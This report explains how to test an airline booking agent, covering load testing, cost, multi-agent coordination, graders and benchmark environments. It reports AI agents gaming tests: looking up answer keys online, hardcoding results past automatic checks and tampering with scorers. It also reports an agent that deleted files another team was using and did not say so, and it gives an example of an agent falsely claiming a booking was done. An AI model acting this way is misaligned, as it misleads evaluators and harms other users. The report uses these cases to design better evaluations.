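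The researchers also argue that reliability is worth measuring separately from capability while agents are imperfect. They accept that a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, so making a model perfectly capable would make it reliable too, but they say current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. Of two agents with equal accuracy, one may fail on the same tasks each time, which a developer can identify and fix, while the other fails on different tasks each time. Astra and Kimi-K3 are close to being such a pair.

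The objection holds for outcome consistency, because greater capability raises the lowest score an agent can get. For a given average success rate, consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. At an average of 80%, it can lie anywhere from 0.36 to 1. The minimum rises to 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, where the metric can barely distinguish one agent from another. The chance of repeated success can still distinguish agents at that level. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has a 37% chance of completing a task 100 times in a row (its pass^100), while one that always completes 99 tasks in 100 and always fails the other has a pass^100 of 99%.

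## Testing quality, speed and cost at production volume

The tests described so far can run on idle servers, a few requests at a time, but the airline's claim covers up to 40 requests a minute. To support that claim, the tester has to check whether the agent is still correct, fast and affordable when hundreds of passengers write in at once.

### What changes as volume grows

One booking change takes many model calls, and most of them must wait for the previous one to finish, so small delays add up. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 14.9 model calls per request on the airline and retail tasks of *τ-bench*. If heavy traffic adds two seconds to each call, the passenger waits about half a minute longer.

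Each call to the model usually includes the conversation so far, so servers cache their calculations for text they have already processed. When many conversations are open, the cache fills up, and the server may drop one conversation's calculations while the agent waits for a tool, then have to process that history again. For mini-SWE-agent, which repairs software, the share of input already in the cache fell from 91% at low load to less than 4% at high load. When its requests rose from 3.38 to 4.5 a minute, the number of calls running at once grew by 83%, but the servers produced only 11% more output.

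The wording of a prompt can have the same effect. The research agent DeerFlow put the current time at the start of its instructions, so every call began differently and the server could reuse almost nothing. Removing the time raised the reused share from under 1% to about 30%. If the airline's prompt includes the time, the time should appear near the end.

In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured ten applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments caused most of the delay or about as much of it as the model did. Rate limits on tools also cap throughput. If a flight search service accepts 300 searches a minute and the agent makes eight per change, the airline can't complete more than 37 changes a minute, however many model servers it rents.

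Storing search results can help. In one commercial search product Chang and colleagues studied, 27% of the distinct queries recurred and made up 67.3% of all search calls. Passengers from the same cancelled flight would also trigger many identical searches. But a stored seat count can be out of date within seconds, so the agent should check the seat again before it charges a card.

### Limits on delay

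Time to first token is the delay between sending a request to a model and receiving the first token of its reply. Time per output token is the average gap between tokens after that. A call that produces N tokens takes roughly

time per call = time to first token + N × time per output token

Operators set service limits on both. *Human-less LLM Serving* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives typical limits for chat of 0.5 to 2 seconds for the first token and 50 to 100 milliseconds for each later one. Suppose the airline's agent makes 15 calls of 100 tokens each, with one second to the first token and 50 milliseconds per token after that. Every call meets the limits, but together they take 15 × (1 + 5), or 90 seconds. The passenger sees only the finished replies, so the airline needs a limit for the whole request, such as the 15 minutes in its claim.

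Tight limits on the delay of every call also reduce how much work the servers can finish. To keep delays short, a server splits long inputs into pieces and works on other replies in between. Lian and colleagues tested this on eight GPUs with a 32-billion-parameter model. The smallest pieces cut output by 15% when inputs were about 8,000 tokens long and by 60% at 64,000. With pieces of a more typical size, the loss at 64,000 tokens was 17%. (The paper reports this as a 20.4% gain from removing the limit.) A company that runs its own servers could therefore relax the limits for calls whose replies no passenger reads.

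### Goodput and the highest admissible load

Goodput counts only the tasks that meet the set limits. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MAServeBench*, a benchmark for servers that run groups of cooperating agents, define it as

task goodput = tasks finished within the limits / T

where T is the length of the observation period. They then look for the highest load the system can take:

λ* = max{λ ∈ Λ_adm | A(λ) ≥ α}

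λ is the rate at which tasks arrive, and A(λ) is the share of attempted tasks that meet the limits at that rate. If there are several kinds of task or several runs, A(λ) is the lowest share among them. Qiu and colleagues set α, the required share, at 95%. Λ_adm contains only the tested rates at which every task eventually finished, no more than four were unfinished when arrivals stopped, and the backlog did not grow during the second half of the test.

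In *MAServeBench*, the limits are deadlines, so a wrong answer delivered on time counts towards goodput. The airline's tester should also require the correct end state. Suppose the airline has added servers since the storm and can now finish 30 changes a minute. The tester sends requests at four rates, for an hour each:

| Requests a minute | Correct | Correct and within 15 minutes | Goodput a minute |
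|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 98% | 9.8 |
| 20 | 97% | 97% | 19.4 |
| 25 | 97% | 96% | 24.0 |
| 40 | 96% | 72% | 28.8 |

Goodput is highest at 40 requests a minute, but at that rate 28% of passengers get a wrong or late result. The highest admissible load among the tested rates is 25 requests a minute, so the system does not meet the airline's claim.

The backlog rule prevents a short test from giving a false pass. At 40 requests a minute, the queue grows by 10 every minute. After half an hour, 300 passengers are waiting, and the last of them will wait 10 minutes. The wait passes 15 minutes only after 45 minutes of testing, so a 30-minute test would find no late requests.

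A setting that increases a server's output can reduce its goodput, the rate of tasks finished on time. On a Huawei chip running a small model, Qiu and colleagues raised the number of requests the server could work on at once from 64 to 128. With single-call tasks at the highest load they tested, output rose by 14.6%, but goodput fell by 22.5%.

Whether steps run in parallel can matter even more. In another experiment, each task included four independent analyses, and about one task arrived per minute. All tasks in the median run met a six-minute deadline when the analyses could run in parallel, but only 4% did when they had to run one after another. With an eight-minute deadline, 88% finished in time even when the analyses ran one after another, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the deadline. The airline's agent could likewise look up the booking and the fare rules at the same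 time.

### Recording sessions and replaying them

A load test needs realistic sessions, but an agent does different work each time it handles the same request. Wang and colleagues ran mini-SWE-agent twice on identical requests, and the number of model calls per request differed between the runs by an average of 12.9, or 76% of the mean (their introduction gives 70%). Over the same two hours, calls spent 65% less total time in the queue in the second run. If an engineer had changed a server setting between the runs, the change would have appeared to cause the improvement.

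Their tool, XPerf, avoids this by recording sessions once and replaying them. During recording, it saves the input and output of every model call, the start and end times of every model and tool call, and which larger step each call belongs to. From these it works out which calls had to wait for which others. During replay, it sends each model call as soon as the calls it depends on have finished, so a faster server gets the next call sooner, as it would in real use. Instead of running each tool, it waits as long as the tool originally took. It can also make the server produce exactly the recorded output. Across eight applications, the replayed requests took within 3% of the original time on average.

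The tester can replay the same recordings at different loads, either by keeping a fixed number of sessions open or by starting them at a set rate. With a fixed number, a new session starts only when another ends, so the queue can't grow without limit as it would in a storm. That method is useful for finding how many sessions the servers can handle at once, but testing the airline's claim requires a set rate. The two are related:

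open sessions = arrivals per minute × minutes per session

If 40 passengers arrive each minute and each session lasts three minutes, 120 sessions are open at once. Simulated passengers answer within seconds, but real ones may put the phone down. If pauses make each session last nine minutes, 360 sessions are open, and each takes up memory even while idle. In the production records Chang and colleagues examined, sessions often waited minutes or hours between steps. The tester should therefore add realistic pauses to sessions recorded with simulated passengers.

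The effect of load differs between agents. In tests of the Qwen3.6-35B-A3B model that each kept a fixed number of sessions open, mini-SWE-agent's throughput was 35% lower with 50 sessions than with 10. DeerFlow, which had almost nothing in the cache to lose, went from 0.64 finished requests a minute with 4 sessions to 0.95 with 36. These figures come from one model on one server, so the airline can't use them to plan its own capacity, but they show why it has to replay its own agent's sessions.

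Adding servers doesn't always increase capacity in proportion either. With four copies of that model, mini-SWE-agent's peak output was 2.26 times that of a single copy when the router sent calls to each copy in turn, and 3.61 times when it kept each session with the copy that held its cache.

### What public recordings missed

Before launch, the airline has no recordings of its agent with real passengers, so it may consider using public ones. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) compared public recordings with their own while preparing to serve four large open models, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3. They first tuned the servers with public recordings of agent sessions. Then they recorded agents working through benchmark tasks on each model and replayed those sessions.

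With the new recordings, the servers could handle only about half as many sessions at once before performance degraded as they could with the public recordings. Each GPU delivered about 60% of the throughput. A company that had bought GPUs on the basis of the public recordings would therefore have needed about two thirds more to reach the throughput it expected. Both comparisons used the same models, and neither measured whether the agents completed their tasks.

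Gretz and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the workloads, because the length of replies and the structure of a session depend on the model that produced them. This is plausible, but the new recordings also came from different tasks and the team replayed them with a different tool, so the comparison doesn't separate these causes.

The new recordings also exposed a fault in the router, which assigns calls to copies of the model. In one set of tasks, every session began with the same 17,000 tokens of tool descriptions. The router sent most of the traffic to the few copies that already had this text in their cache and left the others almost idle. Replacing its estimates of each copy's workload with exact token counts fixed the problem. The public recordings could not reveal the fault because their replayed sessions shared no opening text. The airline's agent would start every conversation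 with the same policy and tools, so its test could easily trigger a similar fault.

After launch, the team compared the recordings with four days of typical agent traffic on GLM-5.3, about 2.2 million requests. All four sets they checked were closer to this traffic in input and output length than the public recordings were, but no single set matched it. The airline should record every common kind of request and replay them in the proportions it expects. It can record simulated passengers or the paid participants who calibrate them. Recording real passengers' messages in full will generally require their consent.

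### Measuring success under load

Replay measures how fast the system is, but not whether the agent still gets bookings right. XPerf fixes the length of each reply or its whole text in advance. Gretz and colleagues let the model write new replies, but their tool answers tool calls with recorded results. In their process, only live runs measure task success.

Live runs are necessary because load can cause errors as well as delays. A fare lookup may time out, and the agent may then quote a fee from memory. A seat may sell while the agent waits for the model. To detect such errors, the tester can fill the servers with replayed sessions and run 280 live requests among them, each with a simulated passenger and a copy of the booking database. The tester then repeats the 280 requests on idle servers. If the agent gets 97% right on idle servers and 92% under load, the load probably lowers accuracy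 by about five percentage points.

The replayed sessions don't call any tools, so they put almost no load on the booking system or the payment service. The last step should therefore be fully live. An hour at 40 requests a minute is 2,400 requests, which would cost about $1,060 at the median price for the *τ-bench* airline tasks. The model that plays the passengers needs its own servers or its own allowance from the provider. Otherwise it and the agent compete for capacity, and the agent looks slower than it is.

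### What a finished task costs

The price of a run is only part of what the airline pays, because somebody has to repair the failures. If staff notice and repair every failure, then

cost per finished task = price of one try + (1 − success rate) × cost of one repair

Suppose repairing a failed task takes ten minutes of staff time and costs $5. An agent that costs $0.40 a try and succeeds 90% of the time then costs an average of 0.40 + 0.10 × 5, or $0.90 per finished task. One that costs $0.10 a try and succeeds 75% of the time averages 0.10 + 0.25 × 5, or $1.35. The second agent is cheaper overall only if a repair costs less than $2.

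Dividing the price by the success rate would give $0.44 and $0.13, which favours the wrong agent. That calculation suits work where a program can detect a failure and try again, which isn't possible once the agent has changed a booking.

The formula also assumes that staff notice every failure. Suppose they notice only half, and each failure they miss costs $200 when the passenger finds out at the airport. The first agent then costs $10.65 per task and the second $25.73. The price of a try hardly matters in this case, and the airline would gain more from detecting more errors than from using a cheaper model.

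Higher volume also requires more staff to repair failed tasks. At 50,000 tasks a day, a 90% success rate leaves 5,000 repairs, which take about 830 hours, or more than 100 people working eight-hour days. At 75%, the airline would need about 260 people. If it has only 50 for this work, unfinished cases pile up even though the agent has no queue. The time limit in the claim should therefore include time spent waiting for staff.

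### Failures too rare for the test to find

Suppose the agent makes no serious mistake in 300 independent test runs. By the formula for the refund limit, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 1%, or 500 a day if the agent handles 50,000 tasks daily. The true number may be far lower, but the test can't rule out 500.

If an agent makes no mistakes in a large number of runs n, the upper limit on its mistake rate is roughly 3/n. To show that the agent makes no more than one such mistake a day at that volume, the tester would need to run about 150,000 different requests without seeing that mistake, which would cost about $66,000.

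It is usually better to concentrate the runs where mistakes are likely, as with the 40 tasks about unaccompanied children. Suppose one task in 2,000, or 25 a day, concerns a child travelling alone whose flight has been cancelled. If the tester writes 300 varied cases of this kind and the agent handles them all correctly, the 1% limit applies to those 25 daily tasks, which means at most about one mistake every four days.

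This only works for dangers somebody has thought of. For the rest, the airline can have its tools block the most harmful actions and release the agent to a small share of passengers first. It should also plan for many failures happening at once. One wrong line in a fare file can affect thousands of bookings in an hour, even if the average failure rate over the year is tiny.

### Agents competing for the same seats

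In a test with one agent, the database changes only when that agent changes it. During a storm, the airline runs hundreds of copies of the agent, each serving one passenger, and they all book from the same set of seats. Even if every copy acts reasonably on what it has seen, the overall result may still be poor.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measured this effect in 77 scenarios where several users needed something from a shared resource. It compared a coordinator, a single agent serving all the users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams could exchange messages. The main score was the result for the group, such as the total value of the work completed.

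In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team that could exchange messages and 7% for a team that could not. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25%. The larger teams had different scenarios, so the fall may not be due to size alone.

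In another set, which resembles the airline's work, urgent patients contact a fully booked clinic, and each agent has to move someone else's appointment to get its patient seen in time. A case succeeds only if the urgent patient gets a timely appointment and the displaced patient gets a new one. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 92.6% of cases as a coordinator and 56.9% as a team. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the figures were 96.8% and 92.8%.

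More communication did not reliably help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams scored 81.0% without direct messages and 69.5% with them, although the agents could still read shared patient notes without messaging. Clearer instructions were more effective: Opus 5 teams' scores rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, when they were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call.

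Messages can also arrive too late to affect an agent's decision. In the third set, personal assistants placed a group order or booking, and one user had a special request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but the message had reached the model's input before the order went through in only 47–67% of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73.1% of cases with the check, compared with 45.5% in a rerun without it. The airline's booking tool could work in the same way, refusing a charge until the agent has reread the seat count and the passenger's latest message.

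To measure these effects, the tester can have separate agents rebook 16 passengers from a cancelled flight using one shared copy of the database, with ten seats left tonight and plenty tomorrow. The airline's rules determine who should get the ten seats. The tester counts how many of those seats go to the right passengers and how many the agents promise twice, then gives the same 16 passengers to a single coordinator. If the coordinator fills nine seats correctly and the separate agents fill six, the difference of three comes from dividing the work. Repeating the test with 4, 8 and 32 passengers, and seats in proportion, would show whether the problem grows with the number of passengers.

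### Agents sharing one job

An airline might also split each booking among several agents, so that one searches for flights, another calculates the fare and a third charges the card. These agents share a goal, but each may proceed as if another had checked the passenger's age.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents (one manager and eight programmers). One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to decide how to balance detection against cost. The researchers ran each combination of model and team design about 30 times.

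Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the most capable of the five Claude models in the study. With this model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither a model's score as a single agent nor its gap on another task would have predicted these results.

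Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, but only 3.9 points higher among runs that were alike in these three behaviours. This is a statistical association, and on the news task it held consistently for only one model.

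Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably close the gap. In the most reliable fix, the manager wrote a safety specification, and one programmer, the safety lead, was responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it. For the airline, one agent would have to confirm that the complete booking is allowed for this passenger and have the authority to stop the charge.

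The tester should run the 40 tasks about unaccompanied children with the whole team of agents and again with a single agent, then check the logs to see whether any agent looked at the date of birth before the charge. If the single agent gets 38 right and the team gets 29, and in most of the team's failures no agent checked the age, the airline needs to assign that check to a particular agent. Testing the three agents separately would not reveal the missing check, because each could do its own part correctly in all 40 cases.

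## Grading results

Every success rate depends on a grader that decides which runs succeeded. A program can compare the end state (the database after the agent has finished) with the correct one. A grader can also mark the run against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Or a model judge, which is a language model, can read the run and decide whether it was good enough. All three methods accept some bad bookings and reject some good ones.

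### One request, three graders

Suppose a passenger asks the airline's agent to move her to Friday morning. To grade the result, a program compares the whole database with one correct end state. An employee fills in a rubric using the messages and the log of tool calls, while a model judge uses only the messages.

| What the agent does | End-state check | Rubric | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says it changed the booking but never did | Fail | Fail, if a criterion requires a completed booking | Pass |
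| Makes the right change with a tool reserved for staff | Pass | Fail, if a criterion covers permitted tools | Pass |
| Makes the right change and also alters another passenger's seat | Fail | Pass, unless a criterion covers other records | Pass |
| Makes the right change but tells her the wrong departure time | Pass | Fail, if a criterion covers the time | Pass, unless the messages contradict each other |
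| Books an equally good flight that the answer key leaves out | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Only the last agent deserves to pass, and the end-state check fails it.

The model judge misses the false confirmation because it has nothing to check the agent's message against. *How to Evaluate Production AI Agents*, Banerjee's article about Salesforce's CRMAgentBench test, describes the same problem with refunds. Two runs of one agent can end with the same sentence even though only one of them called the refund tool. Showing the judge the tool log would help, but a program that reads the database is cheaper and more certain.

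The program should compare every record, not just the passenger's own. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) reports that Microsoft's ThinkingBox grades side effects as well as the final records. *ShellBench* (2026) describes a similar rule in AppWorld, a set of 750 tasks in nine simulated apps, where an agent fails if it makes changes that nobody requested.

An end-state check can't detect that an agent took a forbidden route if the permitted route would have left the database in the same state. CRMAgentBench therefore also checks which tools the agent calls, with what inputs and in what order, and a task succeeds only if every check passes. In one marketing task, the agent has to find a campaign's ID before looking up the campaign's returns, so an agent that guesses the ID fails. But strict rules about order can also fail an agent that works correctly. Reading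 the fare rules before the reservation does no harm, for example, so the airline should enforce only the order its policy requires, such as getting a "yes" from the passenger before charging them.

The airline's rule could then be:

pass if S is in G and the log contains no forbidden action

S is the database after the run, and G is the set of all end states that the policy allows for this request. If two flights on Friday morning suit the passenger equally well, G contains an end state for each. *τ-bench* allows only one end state per task, which makes grading simpler but rules out requests with several good answers. Tasks where the agent should refuse need an extra check, because the correct database is the unchanged one and an agent that does nothing would also pass, as it could in *τ-bench*. The tester can require a message that explains the refusal.

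### How the points add up

A rubric lists what to check, and a program, a person or a model does the checking. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) classifies rubrics by evaluation surface (what the grader looks at), verification mechanism (who or what applies each criterion), scoring semantics (how the criteria combine into a score) and criterion origin (where each criterion comes from). For the airline, the grader could look at the database, the log or the messages.

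If the rubric averages ten criteria, an agent that meets nine gets 90%, even if the one it missed was getting the passenger's consent to the charge. The airline can make consent, the correct booking and the correct charge compulsory, and award points only for the other criteria, such as a clear summary.

When a run must meet every criterion to pass, the grader's mistakes compound. If a model judge checks ten criteria and wrongly rejects each satisfied one 2% of the time, with independent errors, a flawless agent passes only 82% of its runs (0.98^10). If a program checks eight of the criteria without error and the judge checks the other two, the pass rate rises to 96%.

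### Faulty answer keys

Reviewers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original *τ-bench*. Besides making agents look overconfident, faulty tasks can change which agent comes first:

| Agent | 26 sound tasks | 24 faulty tasks | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 45% | 65.8% |
| B | 80% | 60% | 70.4% |

In this invented example, B leads on the full test, but A leads on the tasks with valid grades. Deleting tasks also makes the score less precise, so repairing a task is better than dropping it.

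Published repairs to benchmarks have changed scores more than rankings. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports problems in roughly a third of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. It compares 19 agents on the old and repaired versions. Some conclusions about accuracy and efficiency changed, but the leaderboard kept much of its order. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) finds that neighbouring agents in the top ten on SWE-bench Verified differ by less than the errors in the tests. A buyer can therefore still tell a strong agent from a weak one with an imperfect answer key. Smaller errors matter to the airline because it has a fixed minimum of 95%. If faulty tasks wrongly fail 3% of good runs, an agent that is right 97% of the time scores about 94% and falls below that minimum.

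The environment can also cause failures. Kapoor and colleagues found that in three of their benchmarks, agents had hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. Some of those agents might have failed anyway, but the tester should remove the obstacle and run the task again before blaming the agent.

The Terminal-Bench maintainers looked for faults using user reports, records of past runs and reviews by agents, and people made the final decision. The airline can start with tasks that every agent fails and ask two employees to work out the right booking without seeing the answer key. It should also review a sample of passes, because corrections from failed runs alone can only raise the score.

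Testers can find some grading faults before any real agent takes the test. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a set of long engineering tasks, checks that a missing or invalid submission gets the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution gets its expected score. The airline can grade an agent that does nothing, a correct solution by an employee, and several solutions that each contain one deliberate mistake. If any of these gets the wrong grade, the grader needs fixing.

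### Agents that cheat

An agent can also pass by exploiting the test. Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000, and used a language model to search some of the logs for shortcuts. On AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, agents found the official answer online in eight cases, either in the dataset on Hugging Face or in a research paper. On two tests of scientific work, agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to get past the automatic checks.

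Dividing the eight cases by all 21,730 runs would give a misleading rate, because the search for shortcuts covered only three benchmarks. The researchers checked by hand whether a sample of flagged logs showed the behaviour, but this check doesn't measure how many cases the search missed.

The same inspection also found that a scaffold in the official *τ-bench* software leaked real test tasks by including them among the worked examples in its prompt. The team discovered this only after paying for the runs and had to discard the results.

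More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of software files, deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

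An average of 8% could mean that an agent cheats in every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or that it cheats occasionally in all of them. The rates also depend on how many shortcuts the scenarios offer, so they don't predict how often a booking agent would cheat. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which keeps them out of training data but also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults.

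Testers can look for shortcuts in a grader before an agent finds them. In *OWE-Bench*, the developers told agents to maximise their scores without doing the engineering, and in some trials gave them the grader's source code. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026), a Hugging Face guide, describes a test in which agents estimate defects in graphene, a form of carbon, by fitting curves to peaks in light measurements. According to PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), a Korean summary of the guide, a script that only read off the peaks' heights got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the developers added a check on the fitted values of every peak.

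The airline should keep the answer key and the grading program on a machine the agent can't reach. It should also read the logs of some successful runs, because checking only the failures would miss any shortcut that led to a pass.

### Checking a model judge against people

A model judge is useful for criteria that a program can't check, such as whether the agent explained a fee clearly. To validate one, the tester can have two employees grade the same 200 runs separately, without seeing the judge's verdicts, and then settle their differences. Suppose the results are:

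| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| People fail | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The judge agrees with people on 185 of 200 runs, or 92.5%. But a judge that passed everything would agree on 90%, so the tester should use a measure that allows for chance. One is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side passes a run. In the table, p_e is 0.9 × 0.885 + 0.1 × 0.115, or 0.808, which gives a kappa of 0.61. The judge that passed everything would get 0. The tester should also calculate kappa between the two employees before they resolve their disagreements. If their kappa is only 0.6, the criterion is probably unclear, and the airline should rewrite it before attributing low agreement to the judge.

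For the airline, the judge's two error rates matter more than kappa. This judge passes 95% of the good runs but also 30% of the bad ones. If s is the share of good runs it passes, f the share of bad runs it passes, and q the share of all runs it passes, then

true success rate = (q − f) / (s − f)

If the judge passes 91% of a new release's runs, the estimate is (0.91 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or about 94%. This estimate is uncertain because f comes from only 20 bad runs and has a margin of about 20 points either way. With 100 bad runs, the margin would be about 9 points, so the tester should collect more failures or plant faults in good runs. The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates haven't changed. A new release may make mistakes that the judge misses more often, so the tester also needs to grade some of that release's runs by hand.

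### Judges swayed by wording

A model used as a judge may agree with people under one wording of its instructions but not under another. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 12 datasets with five versions of each judging prompt, the original and four paraphrases. For example, the models judged whether a reply was understandable in one version, and whether it was clear and easy to comprehend in another. Human reviewers largely agreed that the versions described the same task.

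Repeated runs with the same prompt had an agreement of 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two sets of grades. When the wording changed, agreement averaged 0.40 in the paper's detailed results, but its text says agreement fell to 0.24. Both figures are well below the 0.80 for ten people given the same reworded instructions, though the comparison is rough because the researchers rescaled the human figure to run from 0 to 1. In some cases, the wording changed which of two models ranked higher.

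Agreement was higher on concrete questions. It was 0.69 on whether an answer followed from the evidence, compared with 0.26 on the overall quality of a conversation. The airline's judge will therefore probably be more consistent with a rubric question such as "Did the agent state the total before charging the card?" than with "Was the agent helpful?" At a temperature of 0.7, agreement fell to 0.39 even with the prompt unchanged.

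Combining the verdicts from all five prompts makes a judge more stable but costs five times as much as using one. Subasic and colleagues also tried a selective method that kept 86% of the benefit for about twice the cost of one prompt. Their judges included GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but none of the strongest current models, so the airline should test how stable its own judge is by rewording the instructions and grading the same runs again.

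### Judges that keep to their own rules

A judge also has to apply the policy it receives. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on classifying requests as safe or unsafe, and examined their use of new facts separately from their use of new rules.

The test of new facts used 194 requests written to include slang or events from after July 2024. Adding an explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the judges' F1 score by 0.06 on average. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests a judge finds with the share of its warnings that are right. Explanations of unrelated terms did no noticeable harm. On a second set of requests, in four other languages, explanations gave no consistent benefit, probably because the judges already knew the terms.

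New rules had much less effect. When the researchers changed the definition of "unsafe", the judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. Developers train models heavily on safety, so judges may follow a changed fare rule more readily than a changed safety rule. But judges also have trouble with context other than changed definitions. Alloula and colleagues cite an earlier test in which judges had to take supplied context into account, and the best one was right barely 55% of the time.

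To check whether the judge applies the policy it is given, the airline can take 100 runs in which the agent charged a $50 fee and have the judge grade each one twice, once under a policy that sets the fee at $50 and once under a policy that sets it at $75. The verdict should change every time. If it changes for only 60 of the runs, the judge isn't reliable for grading fees, and a program should compare the numbers instead.

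### Frozen and live environments

Testers can compare two releases fairly only if they test both on the same flights, fares and rules. A frozen copy of the booking system makes this possible if its clock is frozen too. Otherwise, "next Friday" soon falls after the last flight in the copy. The copy also goes out of date as the airline changes its fares and tools. A live system stays current, but the cheapest flight at ten o'clock may be full by five past, so the right answer can change between runs, and mistakes affect real passengers.

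Some tests avoid part of the problem. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) takes its tasks from real user cases but accepts only questions whose answers stay the same over time. That would rule out most of the airline's work, since seats and prices change constantly. *ClawBench* (2026) sets 153 tasks on 144 live websites and intercepts the last request before it reaches the site. This prevents unwanted purchases, but it means the test can't show whether the site would have accepted the order. *ShellBench* describes Gaia2, which runs 1,120 scenarios on a simulated phone that keeps changing while the agent works.

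*Claw-Eval-Live* (2026) selects tasks using public signals of what people want automated, publishes them as a dated snapshot, and releases new snapshots as demand and models change. Programs written for each task grade what the agent did in a controlled environment of simulated services and isolated workspaces. All agents tested on one snapshot face the same tasks, but scores from different snapshots are not directly comparable, and the agents never use real websites.

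The airline could build a new snapshot every quarter from its own requests. Suppose release 12 scored 96% on the spring tasks and release 13 scores 93% on the summer tasks. To find out whether the agent got worse, the tester runs release 12 on the summer tasks too. If release 12 scores 90%, the summer tasks are harder and release 13 is the better release.

*EverydayBench* (2026) uses the live web and does not grade against fixed answers. It tests 23 agent configurations on 77 tasks, such as making travel plans and recommending products. Programs check whether the response meets the user's constraints, the grader verifies the agent's claims against current sources, and a human-written rubric for each task covers quality. An agent can therefore choose any hotel that meets the request, even one that opened last week.

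Checking answers against live web pages suits open-ended requests better than an answer key does, but the grade then depends on when the check happens. If a price rises between the agent's search and the grader's check, a correct answer looks wrong. Saving dated copies of the pages the agent saw would reduce this problem, though two agents tested on different days would still face somewhat different tasks. With 77 tasks, an 80% score also has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The airline should use saved copies to compare releases, and run a small live test with payments blocked to check whether the copies are out of date.

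### A checklist from the December 2026 guide

Steunebrink covers most of these problems in one guide, which takes four positions on tasks and results and gives advice on environments and rubrics. The airline could turn it into this checklist:

| Item in the guide | What the airline could do |
|---|---|
| Real business value | Take tasks from last quarter's requests |
| Domain experts | Have staff who change bookings write or specify the tasks |
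| Frontier difficulty | Include cases that the best current models sometimes fail |
| Diagnostic results | Report each kind of request and error separately |
| Valid tools | Make test tools accept and reject the same calls as live ones |
| Isolated state | Start every run with a fresh database |
| Time | Fix the clock and the fares, and record their date |
| Security | Keep the answer key and grader out of the agent's reach |
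| Fair rubric | Accept every booking the policy allows |
| Pilot with human judges | Compare the model judge's verdicts with those of employees |
| Control submissions | Grade known good, bad and empty runs |

The position on difficulty is the most open to dispute, because hard tasks help to separate strong models. Banerjee reports that leading models scored near 100% on early versions of CRMAgentBench, and that on the current version the strongest model scored 96% on easy tasks and 66% on hard ones. But most of the airline's requests are ordinary, and a test without them can't be used to estimate how many of the day's 2,000 changes will be right.

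Choosing tasks by difficulty can also distort a comparison. Suppose two agents each fail a different tenth of all tasks. If the tester keeps only the tasks that the first agent fails, that agent scores 0% and the second scores 100%, although both pass 90% of the full set. *OWE-Bench* acknowledges this risk and uses four models to set the difficulty, which reduces the bias against any one of them.

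Hu argues that pass/fail scoring often makes a test seem too easy. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming contests, the top ten agents differ in contest score but tie when they are graded only on whether they beat the median human. Hu proposes giving graded credit for how well an agent did. The airline could grade time and cost this way, but a booking for the wrong passenger shouldn't get partial credit.

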